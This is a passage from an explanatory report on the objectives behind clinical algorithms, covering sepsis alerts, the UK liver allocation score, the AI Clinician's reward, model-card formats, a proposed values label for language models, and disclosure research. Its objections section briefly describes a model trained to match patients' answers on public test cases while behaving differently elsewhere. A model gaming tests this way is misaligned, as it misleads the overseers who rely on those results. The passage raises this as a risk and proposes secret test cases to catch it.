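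Once the organisation knows the actual target, it must find a way to measure the ideal one. For the emergency department, Obermeyer and colleagues asked doctors and experienced nurses which conditions they would never want to miss, then translated the answers into diagnoses, test results and outcomes in the hospital's records. They focused mainly on missed cases, because a quick assessment of someone who turns out to be well uses few resources. In a care programme with few places, a wrongly chosen patient takes a place from someone else, so they cared more about whether patients with equal scores had equal needs.

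The hospital then sorts patients into bands by score and plots the average outcome in each band, separately for each group. If it has not recorded race, it can estimate the differences between groups from patients' surnames and addresses, though this method is too unreliable for decisions about individuals. The playbook recommends repeating the plot with several measures of health, since each is incomplete.

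Sometimes the organisation can fill such a gap. One of the playbook's partners wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes. Training a model on all patients would have meant counting everyone without a blood-sugar test as healthy, so the partner trained it only on people who had taken the test. It then used the model to score the rest and planned to send home testing kits to those with the highest scores. In early results, the people identified were disproportionately patients of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods.

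As with no-show scores, an audit becomes harder once staff act on the predictions, because a prediction looks wrong when the help it prompted succeeds. The Boston researchers avoided this problem because clinicians did not see the Epic model's scores at the time. A hospital can test a new product in the same way before staff start using its scores. Patients and journalists cannot do this because they lack the scores and the records, and a small hospital may have the data but nobody to analyse them. A regulator could first ask for the inventory and the list of targets, then demand a full comparison for the algorithms that look most doubtful.

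### Trials that measure patients' outcomes

Even a score with a good target may not help patients. The most direct way to test whether it does is to randomly assign patients or hospitals to care with or without the algorithm and compare outcomes, which researchers can do without knowing the target. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one such trial, in 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An automatic warning in the patient's record, together with a message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Over 28 days, patients spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. Because the trial tested the warning and the pharmacist together, the software alone may not bring the same benefit.

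Other alerts have changed little. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* includes a trial by Scott and colleagues in which sites switched on septic shock alerts in random order. Early sepsis treatment was given to 39.0% of patients in one group and 38.9% in the other, and the alerts had no material effect on shock or the time to antibiotics. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, which is encouraging on average, though individual systems vary.

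Studies without random assignment can overstate an algorithm's benefit. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 study of Epic's model in one health system, compared outcomes during four months when scores were visible with predictions based on the previous 14 months. In-hospital mortality was 1.21%, against a predicted 1.82% without the model, which is a third fewer deaths from all causes. Sepsis contributes to roughly one in three hospital deaths in the United States, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to account for the whole difference. Something else probably improved at the same time, or the prediction was too high.

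Researchers must also choose an outcome for a trial, and they can choose a poor one just as developers can. In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of sepsis patients given antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. Faster treatment is a reasonable goal, but it is a proxy for survival, and a hospital could also achieve it by giving antibiotics to many people who don't need them. A trial that measured only the speed of treatment would not detect that harm.

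## Can a published objective aimed at health still fail patients?

Many of the algorithms described so far belong to companies that keep the workings secret and profit from their use. Problems can also arise when a public body runs the algorithm and publishes its medical aim, as the United Kingdom's system for offering donated livers shows. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation, has used a Transplant Benefit Score to rank adults for many of these livers. It makes no profit from the choice, and it publishes the aim, the inputs and regular monitoring reports. But the original score gave patients with liver cancer much lower priority than NHSBT's own advisers thought right, and critics say it undervalues transplants for young adults.

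### How the liver score ranks patients

NHS Blood and Transplant counted 781 people on the UK liver transplant waiting list on 31 March 2025. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three ways to choose among them. Allocating by need offers each liver to the sickest patient, which keeps deaths on the list low, but the sickest may not live as long afterwards. Allocating by utility offers it to the person who will live longest with it, which gets the most years from the organ but leaves sicker patients waiting. Allocating by benefit favours the person whose life the transplant will extend the most.

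NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) explains why the UK chose benefit. In 2013 NHSBT asked a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. The group recommended benefit a year later. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the two statistical models behind the score. One predicts survival on the waiting list and the other survival after a transplant.

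Let S₀(t) be the chance that a patient will be alive t years from now without a transplant, and S₁(t) the chance with the liver on offer. Then:

score = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt

Each integral is the average time the patient will be alive during the next five years, so the score is the time the transplant is expected to add within that period. The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood results and tumour size, and six about the donor, so a patient's score changes from one liver to the next.

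The score decides only some transplants. Children and people with sudden liver failure have their own priority rules. A random draw sets aside about one liver in ten for patients with certain less common conditions, whom NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) ranks by waiting time. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver goes to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* shows that 2,389 livers went to patients through score-based offers between March 2018 and September 2025, a little over a third of the 6,623 transplants from deceased donors in that time.

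### Why five years favours older patients

Grace, who is 30, and Henry, who is 62, are invented patients with equally damaged livers. The table shows how many years each can expect to live with and without a transplant, depending on how far into the future the calculation extends.

| Period counted | Grace with / without | Grace's gain | Henry with / without | Henry's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
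| Next 5 years | 4.7 / 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.4 / 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Next 10 years | 9.0 / 2.9 | 6.1 | 7.7 / 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Whole life | 35 / 3 | 32 | 13 / 2 | 11 |

Henry gains more over five years, so he gets the liver. Over ten years Grace gains slightly more than he does, and over a lifetime almost three times as much. No patient's score can exceed five years minus the time they would live without a transplant. Even if the operation were certain to keep Grace alive until she was 90, her score could not exceed 2.5 years, which is below Henry's.

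Most people survive for most of the five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a transplant differs little between young and old. The ranking then depends mainly on how soon each patient would die without one, and older patients tend to die sooner. A 2024 study by Attia and colleagues in The Lancet Healthy Longevity found that this effect was large. Some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes this finding.

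According to the patient groups, the designers used five years because they had no longer-term data when the scheme began. A 20-year forecast would have involved a lot of guesswork. But stopping at five years gives every later year a value of zero, which disadvantages young patients most. A lifetime count would have the opposite problem, putting almost every 30-year-old ahead of almost every 60-year-old. Choosing the period is partly a decision about fairness between ages, which better data cannot settle.

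There is also a good argument for offering this liver to Henry. Grace is likely to survive longer on the list and may get another one. If she receives a liver next year, she will have had another year of illness and some added risk, a far smaller loss than the 32 years in the table. The argument is weaker if other patients keep outranking her, or if she becomes too ill for surgery while she waits.

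The results so far partly support the scheme. Deaths on the waiting list fell in its first two years, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Later figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the yearly groups since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic temporarily closed some transplant centres, so neither the best nor the worst year reliably shows the score's effect. According to agediscrimination.info, younger patients already waited longer before 2018, so the score did not create the age gap by itself.

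The score also counts only survival. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties, can make life miserable long before it kills. One patient in the joint statement waited more than three years and became too ill to work or do anything except nap on the sofa. Time spent that ill still counts in full as survival without a transplant, which lowers the patient's score.

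### Patients with liver cancer

A fault in the forecasts put cancer patients at a disadvantage. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a November 2021 paper for its liver advisers, reports that people with the main type of liver cancer made up 21% of the waiting list but received 12% of the transplants. When NHSBT's statisticians simulated the scheme with 559 donors and 1,194 patients, the score in use at the time ranked a cancer patient first for only 5% of donors.

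The main difficulty was predicting survival without a transplant. Nearly everyone leaves the list within two years because they receive a liver, die or come off it for some other reason. The records therefore contain very few deaths in years three to five, but the formula needs an estimate for those years. The results depended heavily on technical choices, such as which year's patients served as the reference group. Across ten versions based on the UK's own records, a cancer patient came top for between 2% and 24% of donors.

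The working group replaced the unstable part of the forecast with published survival rates. For cancer, it used a study of patients who had seemed suitable for a transplant but never received one. The table compares the group's recommended version with the original score and actual outcomes.

| | Actual allocation | Original score, simulated | Recommended score, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer patients' share of transplants (actual) or top rankings (simulated) | 12% | 5% | 15% |
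| Patients who died or became too ill | 61 | 49 | 48 |
| Estimated years of life | not given | 4,086 | 3,886 |
| Recipients aged 60 or over | 38% | not given | 45% |

The recommended score produced about 200 fewer years of life than the original, a loss of 5%, with almost the same number of deaths. The advisers still preferred it, largely because it gave cancer patients fairer access. In effect, they were pursuing a second aim that was not in the published formula. The change also made the age problem worse, because cancer patients tend to be older and giving them more livers left fewer for young patients.

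NHSBT updated the score's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it further corrected the model for patients without cancer by removing the effect of being a hospital inpatient. In April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the cancer change had worked.

### Predicting what would have happened otherwise

Half of the liver score is a forecast of how long a patient would live without a transplant. The records cannot show this directly, because some patients did receive transplants and nobody can observe how long they would have lived without one. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes the general problem as target specification bias, which arises when the recorded target differs from the quantity decision-makers have in mind. Usually they want to know what would happen under a particular treatment,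 whereas the records show what happened under the treatment each patient received.

Tal's main example is the pneumonia model mentioned at the start, which rated people with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. In 1995 Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. He trained a neural network that predicted death well, with an AUC of 0.86. A second program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors recognised that the aggressive treatment was the likely cause.

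The recorded risk for a group of patients is a mixture:

recorded risk = (share given intensive care × risk with it) + (share given ordinary care × risk with that)

Suppose 20% of patients with asthma would die under ordinary care and 5% under intensive care, and 90% get intensive care. Their recorded death rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%, or 6.5%. Suppose also that patients without asthma all get ordinary care and 10% of them die. A perfectly accurate model will rate asthma patients as being at lower risk, although under the same ordinary care they are twice as likely to die. If a hospital relied on the model and stopped giving them intensive care, deaths per 100 asthma patients would rise from 6.5 to 20.

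This differs from the label choice bias in the 2019 cost study, where the model predicted the wrong outcome. In the pneumonia study, death was the right outcome to predict, and the deaths were counted correctly. Tal therefore argues that choosing a better label cannot fully solve the problem. Recording asthma patients' risk under ordinary care would require withholding the treatment that keeps them alive.

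Instead, researchers have to estimate the missing outcome. Tal compares this to how physicists check atomic clocks. The official definition of a second assumes an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists therefore vary the conditions, calculate what the clock would do in the ideal case and report the remaining uncertainty. A hospital could similarly compare asthma patients who did and did not get intensive care. But the patients doctors kept on an ordinary ward were probably less ill to begin with. If the records do not capture that difference, the estimate will still make ordinary care look too safe.

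### The AI Clinician

Learning which treatment to give is even harder, because the program has to predict the result of every option. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician in Nature Medicine. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for intensive-care patients with sepsis. They trained it on about 17,000 admissions in Boston and tested it on about 79,000 from other American hospitals.

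The method, reinforcement learning, finds the series of actions with the highest expected reward. Every four hours, the program uses 48 measurements to place the patient in one of 750 groups, then chooses among 25 dose combinations. In the Boston data, the reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. Ignoring a small discount for delay, a dose that leads to 80% survival has an expected reward of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, and one that leads to 70% survival has an expected reward of 40.

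Few clinical algorithms have had such a clear objective, but like the liver score, it left things out. It assigned the same +100 to a patient who had gone back to work by day 90, one who would need dialysis for life, and one who died on day 91.

Komorowski's team reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the program recommended. On average, the program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. But doctors give larger doses to patients who look sicker, and the records do not contain everything doctors see. Even a program that always recommended no treatment would look good by this measure, because untreated patients would mostly be the healthiest and so would die less often.

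Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to patients whose whole course of treatment resembled the program's advice. Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2018 that this may leave very few patients with any real weight in the result. If doctors chose the recommended dose 30% of the time, the chance of matching it ten times in a row would be 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Among 17,000 patients, there would probably be no complete match. Methods that accept partial matches use more of the data but depend on more assumptions. In 2019 Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the advice for individual patients and disputed that the program had learned the best treatment.

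Later work has dealt with safety more successfully than with benefit. In 2022, Paul Festor and members of the original team defined four kinds of dangerous decision. In tests on past patient records, the AI Clinician made fewer decisions of three kinds than doctors did, with no significant difference in the fourth. The researchers then changed the reward to discourage such decisions, and the retrained program was safer without performing worse on their other measures. The study shows how a published reward can be improved, but whether patients would live longer remains unknown.

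Randomised trials have tested giving patients less fluid. In the CLASSIC trial of 2022, 42.3% of septic shock patients on restricted fluids died within 90 days, against 42.1% under standard care. CLOVERS, an American trial published in 2023, compared giving less fluid and earlier vasopressors with giving more fluid, and also found no significant difference in deaths. Both trials applied a single policy to each group, so they do not rule out a benefit from tailoring doses to each patient. They do suggest that the average difference between the program's advice and doctors' practice would not by itself have improved survival.

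### What publication made possible

Outsiders could find these faults because they had something to examine. Attia's team modelled how the liver score affected patients of different ages without needing a court order, whereas the *Lokken* plaintiffs had to sue for documents about nH Predict and still did not get its data and rules. Researchers can apply for access to the Boston records behind the AI Clinician, so critics could repeat parts of the analysis. NHSBT's own monitoring report also discloses that an untested change to the liver system in September 2019 affected how many patients the system named for offers, and that NHSBT removed the change eight days later.

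A published formula can still be hard to use. The patient groups said the weight given to each input was unclear and asked for an independent review of the calculation. A patient may know that age and blood results matter but not be able to work out why the last five livers went to other people. Publishing the formula did not guarantee quick repairs either. In *NLOS*, its September 2025 response to a draft official review, PSC Support complained that NHSBT had left some agreed changes undone for more than five years.

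According to PSC Support, the draft review recommended a simpler score based on need that takes quality of life into account and does not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed an appeals process and a tool for calculating a patient's priority. Moving from benefit to need would change the objective itself. It could give patients a rule they find easier to understand, but reduce the years of life gained after transplantation.

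Public pressure has changed another transplant rule. On 2 December 2026, The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* reported that NHSBT would give children much higher priority for suitable adult hearts. The old rule put children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and doctors and families had objected that children waited five times as long as adults.

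Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the liver review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written the papers criticising how the score handled age and cancer.

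## What would a statement of objectives contain, and would it help?

NHSBT published the aim of its liver score, but most hospital software comes with much less information. Since 2018, several groups have proposed standard documents that developers could publish voluntarily. Most of these documents focus on how well a model works and for whom, and they differ in how much they would reveal about the model's objective.

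### Cards, labels and reports

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers release a one- or two-page card with each trained model. The card would state who developed the model, its intended and unsuitable uses, its decision threshold and its performance in different groups. It has no separate line for the model's target. Mitchell and colleagues expected readers to infer possible conflicts of interest from the developer's name, and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training methods.

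A model's performance by group can look fine even when its target is wrong, as it would have on an accurate card for the 2019 cost model. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) argues that cards expose possible bias by showing, for example, whose records the developer used. That helps when a group is missing from the data, but the cost model's target would still have been wrong with complete records.

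The "Model Facts" label came about after a model was nearly misused. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicted deaths in hospital so that doctors could discuss goals of care early with high-risk patients. During planning, someone asked whether it could also choose patients for intensive care. The team remembered the pneumonia model that rated people with asthma as low-risk, and designed a one-page label with directions and warnings for clinicians. A newer template, Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025), has lines for the outcome, its exact definition, the action the score should prompt and who funded development. With such a label, a hospital considering Epic's first sepsis model would have learned from the definition line that "sepsis" meant cases billed as sepsis.

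The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and software companies, has a similar card. Its template has a field for "outcome(s) and output(s)", but the instructions in CHAI (2024) cover only the type and value of the output, such as a prediction or a classification. A developer could enter "a risk score from 0 to 100" without naming the target. The card also has a field for who funded the technical work, but none for how customers pay the supplier. According to CHAI's *Applied Model Card*, 36 organisations back the public registry of these cards. One is Innovaccer, which reviews Medicare requests in Ohio under the WISeR pilot. Innovaccer could fill in every field of a card for its review software without mentioning its share of the savings.

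The reward report, proposed by Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, comes closest to a statement of objectives. It is for systems that learn from rewards, and for any model that developers retrain on data its own use has influenced. Designers state the goal in words, list the measures that make up the reward, and explain which other measures they monitor and why they left those out of the reward. They also describe how the system might score well while failing at its purpose. A changelog records each revision and the reason for it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) presents the reward report as a third document that covers the optimisation problem, alongside the datasheet for the data and the model card for the model.

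In a Reward Report, the AI Clinician's developers would have had to explain why the reward counted only survival to day 90. A clinic using a no-show model could commit to reviewing its report if absences rose among the patients it double-booked. The published examples cover a chatbot, a game-playing program, content recommendations and traffic control, so the format's value in hospitals is untested.

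| Format | Target | Threshold | Supplier's financial interest | Choices when values conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | No separate field | Yes | Developer's name only | Free text on ethics |
| Model Facts, 2025 template | Outcome and its definition | No separate field | Who funded development | No |
| CHAI card | Outcome and output, loosely defined | No separate field | Who funded the technical work; reimbursement status | Free text on ethics |
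| Reward Report | Goal, reward and reasons for both | No separate field | Stakeholders' interests, but not payment | How designers weighted parts of the reward |
| VIM label | Any viewpoint the developer built in | Tendency to intervene, from tests | Any alignment with a payment model | Test results beside people's choices |

### The Values In the Model label

A list of fields works less well for a language model, which has no single clinical target to declare. The Values In the Model (VIM) label, proposed in *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026), would therefore combine what developers declare with tests of what the system does. The proposal came from RAISE, a project on responsible AI in healthcare. Participants at the project's September 2025 conference worked on a framework for testing AI systems' values, according to Harvard Medical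 School's Center for Bioethics (2025). The conference's supporters included Microsoft, Palantir and Abridge, which sells AI note-taking software.

Goldberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. One system, shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service, recommends an MRI scan to rule out rare but serious causes. Another, tuned by an insurer, recommends watchful waiting and suggests that physical therapy could speed his recovery. A doctor could defend either answer, so both systems would pass a test of medical knowledge. The case does not show that a hospital or insurer has tuned a system this way.

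In the first part of the label, the developer would declare any viewpoint it had built into the model. It would disclose, for instance, that it had used reinforcement learning to encourage more interventions, or had instructed the model to act for a provider that earns more when it provides more services. The label would separate values about dividing resources, which often follow from a business model, from values about one patient's care, such as how to weigh comfort against a longer life.

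*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) notes that language models can make choices that conflict with the values they state. The second part of the label would therefore report how the system behaves on a large library of cases in which values conflict. Patients, clinicians, insurers, ethicists and others would help to write and check the cases, and the system's answers would be compared with theirs.

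One case in the proposal concerns a young woman in hospital with heart complications of anorexia. She refuses oral supplements and has not eaten more over 24 hours, but her weight has been stable since admission. Her doctors must decide whether to place a feeding tube against her will. In the survey, 47% of clinicians put the duty to protect her autonomy first, and 53% the duty to prevent imminent harm. The team also put the case to 14 language models, and their answers varied. Some supported intervening by force, some supported deferring to her wishes or watchful waiting, and some mentioned legal liability.

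A label should report the share of each group that agrees with the model's recommendation, because reporting only whether it matches the majority view would hide how close this vote was. A survey that found a 53% to 47% split would need about 1,070 clinicians to rule out an even split at the usual 95% level. If 53% of clinicians, 30% of patients and 65% of insurers' staff would place the tube, the label for a model that always recommends it should show all three figures. Even then, the 30% describes patients in general, and this patient has already said what she wants.

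The label would also need separate results for different kinds of illness. In Basu's small test, GPT-5.2 rated its own advice 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated its advice 2 in both. An average of 3.5 for GPT-5.2 would match neither case. Basu also told GPT-5.2 to disclose its default leaning before and after it read the patient's preferences. With that instruction, its advice moved in the expected direction for five of eight preferences instead of four, a change too small to distinguish from chance. According to Basu, the RAISE group concluded that no existing organisation had all the expertise needed to run such a labelling system.

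The third part is a record of what the system does in use, and the proposal cites a logging system called MedLog as a way to keep one. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes software that creates a record each time a model interacts with a person, another algorithm or an automated workflow. Each record has nine fields, including the model, the user, the inputs, the outputs and what happened afterwards. In trials across the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam, the logs showed that an attendance model became less accurate in severe weather and that laboratory testing rose after alerts about intensive-care patients. Such a log could also reveal a change that no test of the model would catch. For example, if a company like EviCore raised its threshold for automatic approval, the share of requests going to human reviewers would jump from one day to the next.

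### A statement for a care-management score

None of these formats covers every part of an ordinary predictive score's objective. The statement below is an invented example for a hospital that uses a score to choose patients for extra nursing support.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which 600 of our 20,000 adult primary care patients get a nurse coordinator |
| Ideal target | How much a coordinator would improve the patient's health over the next year |
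| Actual target | Whether the patient has at least one unplanned hospital admission in the next 12 months, according to insurance claims |
| Known gaps | The score predicts risk, not benefit. It is too low for people who stay at home when seriously ill. At equal scores, Medicaid patients have 3.9 active chronic conditions and commercially insured patients 3.4. |
| Threshold | A predicted risk of 40%. The head of care management set it in March 2026 because 12 nurses can each look after 50 patients. |
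| Staff rules | Doctors may add or remove patients, and did so 85 times last year. No one's pay or targets depend on following the score. |
| Payment | The hospital pays the supplier $120,000 a year, whoever the score selects. The hospital keeps part of any savings on 9,000 of the patients. |
| Outcomes checked | Admissions, deaths and chronic conditions, every six months, by race, language and type of insurance. We have not tested whether the programme helps the patients it selects. |
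| Unsuitable uses | Refusing, shortening or ending any other care |

The most important line is the actual target. It should name a recorded quantity, its source and the period it covers, so that someone else with the same data could calculate it. For example, "expected medical costs over the next twelve months" meets this standard, unlike "predictive risk score".

A doctor can use the gaps line to see which patients to look for below the threshold. Someone like Beth, who struggles to get time off for appointments, might also delay going to hospital, and her doctor could add her. The threshold line distinguishes a staffing limit from a medical judgement. A 40% threshold treats a missed patient as 1.5 times as bad as a wasted place, a ratio that nobody at the hospital chose. Patients may also want the threshold explained. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional,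 and developer perspectives*, patients had trouble understanding why a tool recommended a mental health referral above a risk of 30% and what happened to people just below that level.

### What happens when people disclose a conflict

The closest experimental evidence on whether such a statement would help comes from studies of advisers who disclose a financial interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people did not discount conflicted advice enough and that disclosure could make the advice worse. Advisers may feel that, having given fair warning, they are free to put their own interests first. They may also exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say.

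Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advice, using 97 pairs of people in Pittsburgh. Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 were filled. The other person saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within 10. The adviser earned $5 if that estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. When advisers had to reveal how they were paid, 67% gave biased advice, compared with 33% of those who did not. The people they advised trusted them less but still did worse, overestimating by 100 dots on average instead of 14.

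The result reversed in a second experiment, where advisers could refuse the conflict by choosing to earn $5 for an accurate estimate instead of $10 for a large overestimate. With disclosure, the share who chose the conflicted payment fell from 63% to 33%, and the share of accurate estimates rose from 14% to 35%. Most of those who turned down the conflict gave ethical reasons.

The second experiment is the more encouraging comparison for clinical algorithms. Suppliers and hospitals can often choose a fixed fee over a share of savings, and having to publish the contract might encourage them to do so. Disclosure is less promising where companies cannot remove the conflict, as with the WISeR companies, whose payment formula is set by CMS. Disclosure could also make the people who sell and configure the software less careful, because they may feel that a warning on the label licenses them to exaggerate.

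Researchers disagree about how far the harmful effect extends to medicine. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically reduced bias among professional advisers, whose norms put the client first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments that favoured disclosure often made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. A doctor with a conflict usually believes their own advice, and nobody can easily prove it wrong. Cain helped produce the original finding and so has a stake in the dispute. But the point applies well to algorithms, because the MRI scan for back pain is easy to defend whatever led the system to recommend it.

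The best evidence from real patients comes from a trial at a large US hospital, reported in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021). The trial randomly assigned 1,903 patients to receive appointment letters with or without a disclosure of their doctor's industry payments. Each doctor had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Patients who received the disclosure knew more about their doctor's finances, but they trusted the doctor as much as other patients did and missed or cancelled no more appointments. The letters did not change where people went for care, though some patients may have decided that the payments did not matter.

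Expertise may not make people more responsive to disclosures. Lab Manager's *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* describes a study in which disclosures had no effect on how a journal's reviewers judged papers, even when they reported conflicts of interest. A hospital committee that reads "the supplier keeps 25% of savings" may likewise do nothing about it unless it has a rule for how to respond.

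### Whether clinicians read the cards

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many clinicians read model cards. Sendak and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their own label still needed rigorous testing, and pointed to "Drug Facts" boxes, which researchers had already evaluated in several randomised trials. In a similar trial, doctors could see a score with or without its target and pick patients for a care programme. The label would have failed if doctors who read "predicts next year's spending" chose the same patients as those who read "risk score".

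Interviews suggest that clinicians will often not read a separate document. Participants in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted the information available inside the software whenever they used it, and warned that clinicians may otherwise ignore or misunderstand it. One person interviewed for *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* said that some doctors will not use anything they have to look up in another system. For a busy doctor, the most useful part of the invented statement may be one line beside the score: "Chance of an unplanned admission within a year. Too low for people who avoid hospital."

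Buyers have more time and more reason to read. CHAI's *How Transparency Can Accelerate Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports on 15 health systems that took between two weeks and two months to evaluate each product and spent much of that time chasing missing documents. They found the CHAI card a useful starting point. CHAI's list of common questions covers validation, monitoring, limitations and fit with existing work. None of the questions is about what the model was trained to predict or how the supplier earns its money, so a better card would help only if buyers also learned to ask about these things.

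### Objections and replies

A company can comply with any template and reveal little, for example by giving its goal as "supports better outcomes" and its target as "clinical risk". For predictive models, requiring a target that someone else could calculate prevents much of this vagueness. For language models, the VIM tests depend less on the company's wording, because testers record what the system recommends.

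Tests can be gamed, however. Once a library of cases is public, later models will probably be trained on it, as Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could also train a model to answer like patients on the test cases without changing how it behaves elsewhere. The organisation that runs the library could keep some cases secret and replace them regularly. If a model agreed with 80% of patients on the public cases and 55% on the secret ones, the gap would be a warning. A good library is expensive to maintain, though, because every new case needs answers from patients, clinicians and insurers. Logs from real use offer another check, provided someone other than the supplier can read them.

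Trade secrets are a weaker objection to naming a target than to publishing code. A competitor told that a score predicts unplanned admissions would still lack the data, inputs and formula behind it. Nabla, which put its card in CHAI's registry, says that transparency does not mean giving away intellectual property. Payment terms are more sensitive, because suppliers may charge hospitals different prices. A statement could give the basis of payment, such as a fixed fee or a share of savings, without the amount. CMS published the whole payment formula for WISeR, and companies still took part.

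The burden on small developers depends on the format. Nabla found that most of the information for its card already existed in other documents. Healthcare Dive reports that developers can upload cards to the registry free of charge without joining CHAI. But Sendak and colleagues want a new label for each place that adopts a model, with local results, so a product in 100 hospitals would need 100 labels. Hospitals would have to do much of that work, and small ones may lack the staff. The short statement above takes less work, since most of its lines come from the contract and the model's specification. The comparison at equal scores takes the most work. VIM tests would need a large survey, but one survey could be used for every model.

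The hardest objection to answer is that patients usually cannot choose another algorithm. A person in a nursing facility whose payment is about to end cannot switch in time to an insurer that predicts length of stay differently. Disclosure could even make things worse. In *The burden of disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in six experiments that it can lower people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure they feel to follow it. Cain and Banker add that the pressure eases when people can leave quietly, which this patient cannot do.

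A statement can still help such a patient through other people. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that those affected by a model would use its card to seek remedies. If a daughter knew that the end date for her mother's coverage came from the average stay of similar patients, she could argue on appeal that this average is not an assessment of her mother. A doctor, a journalist or a regulator could use the same information on behalf of many patients.

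All of this depends on the statement existing. In Sah and Loewenstein's third experiment, voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well as compulsory disclosure. The share of advisers who accepted the conflict of interest was 23% when disclosure was voluntary, 16% when it was compulsory and 39% when there was none. But the researchers told the people receiving advice whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose. A hospital can make a missing statement equally noticeable by refusing to buy software without one, but patients who do not know that an algorithm scored them will not notice that its statement is missing.

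## Who must disclose an objective, and who answers for a wrong one?

A hospital can refuse to buy software that comes without a statement of its objective, but only a law can require one from every supplier. The closest US equivalent applies to electronic health records, and its disclosure duties end on 28 December 2026. US rules for insurers mostly govern how insurers make decisions about patients, not what their software predicts. The European Union will require developers to record the objective, but in a file that hospitals and patients will not normally see.

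### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department (HHS), certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals and doctors need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects what they are paid (National Law Review, 2026). When HHS (2023) announced its rule on algorithms, it said that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors used certified software.

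That rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), is usually called HTI-1. From January 2025 it required companies to supply 31 facts, or "source attributes", about each predictive tool in their certified software. The facts cover the tool's output, purpose, unsuitable uses, training data, fairness, outside testing, performance, monitoring and updates. ONC refused to limit the rule to high-risk tools. It pointed out that a tool that predicts missed appointments may seem low-risk but still affect the care of millions.

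Only selected users at each hospital or clinic could see the information, because ONC declined to make companies publish it. Those users could discuss it in public. ONC also thought that a patient's legal right to their own records could extend to the source attributes of a tool used in a decision about them, though the patient would first have to know that the tool existed.

HTI-1 covered only tools that a certified company supplied as part of its own product, so it applied to the sepsis model in Epic's records software but not to a risk score that a hospital bought separately or to an insurer's own program, such as nH Predict. ONC had wanted certified software to show when information about other companies' tools was missing, but it dropped most of that plan after developers objected.

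### Would they have revealed a cost target?

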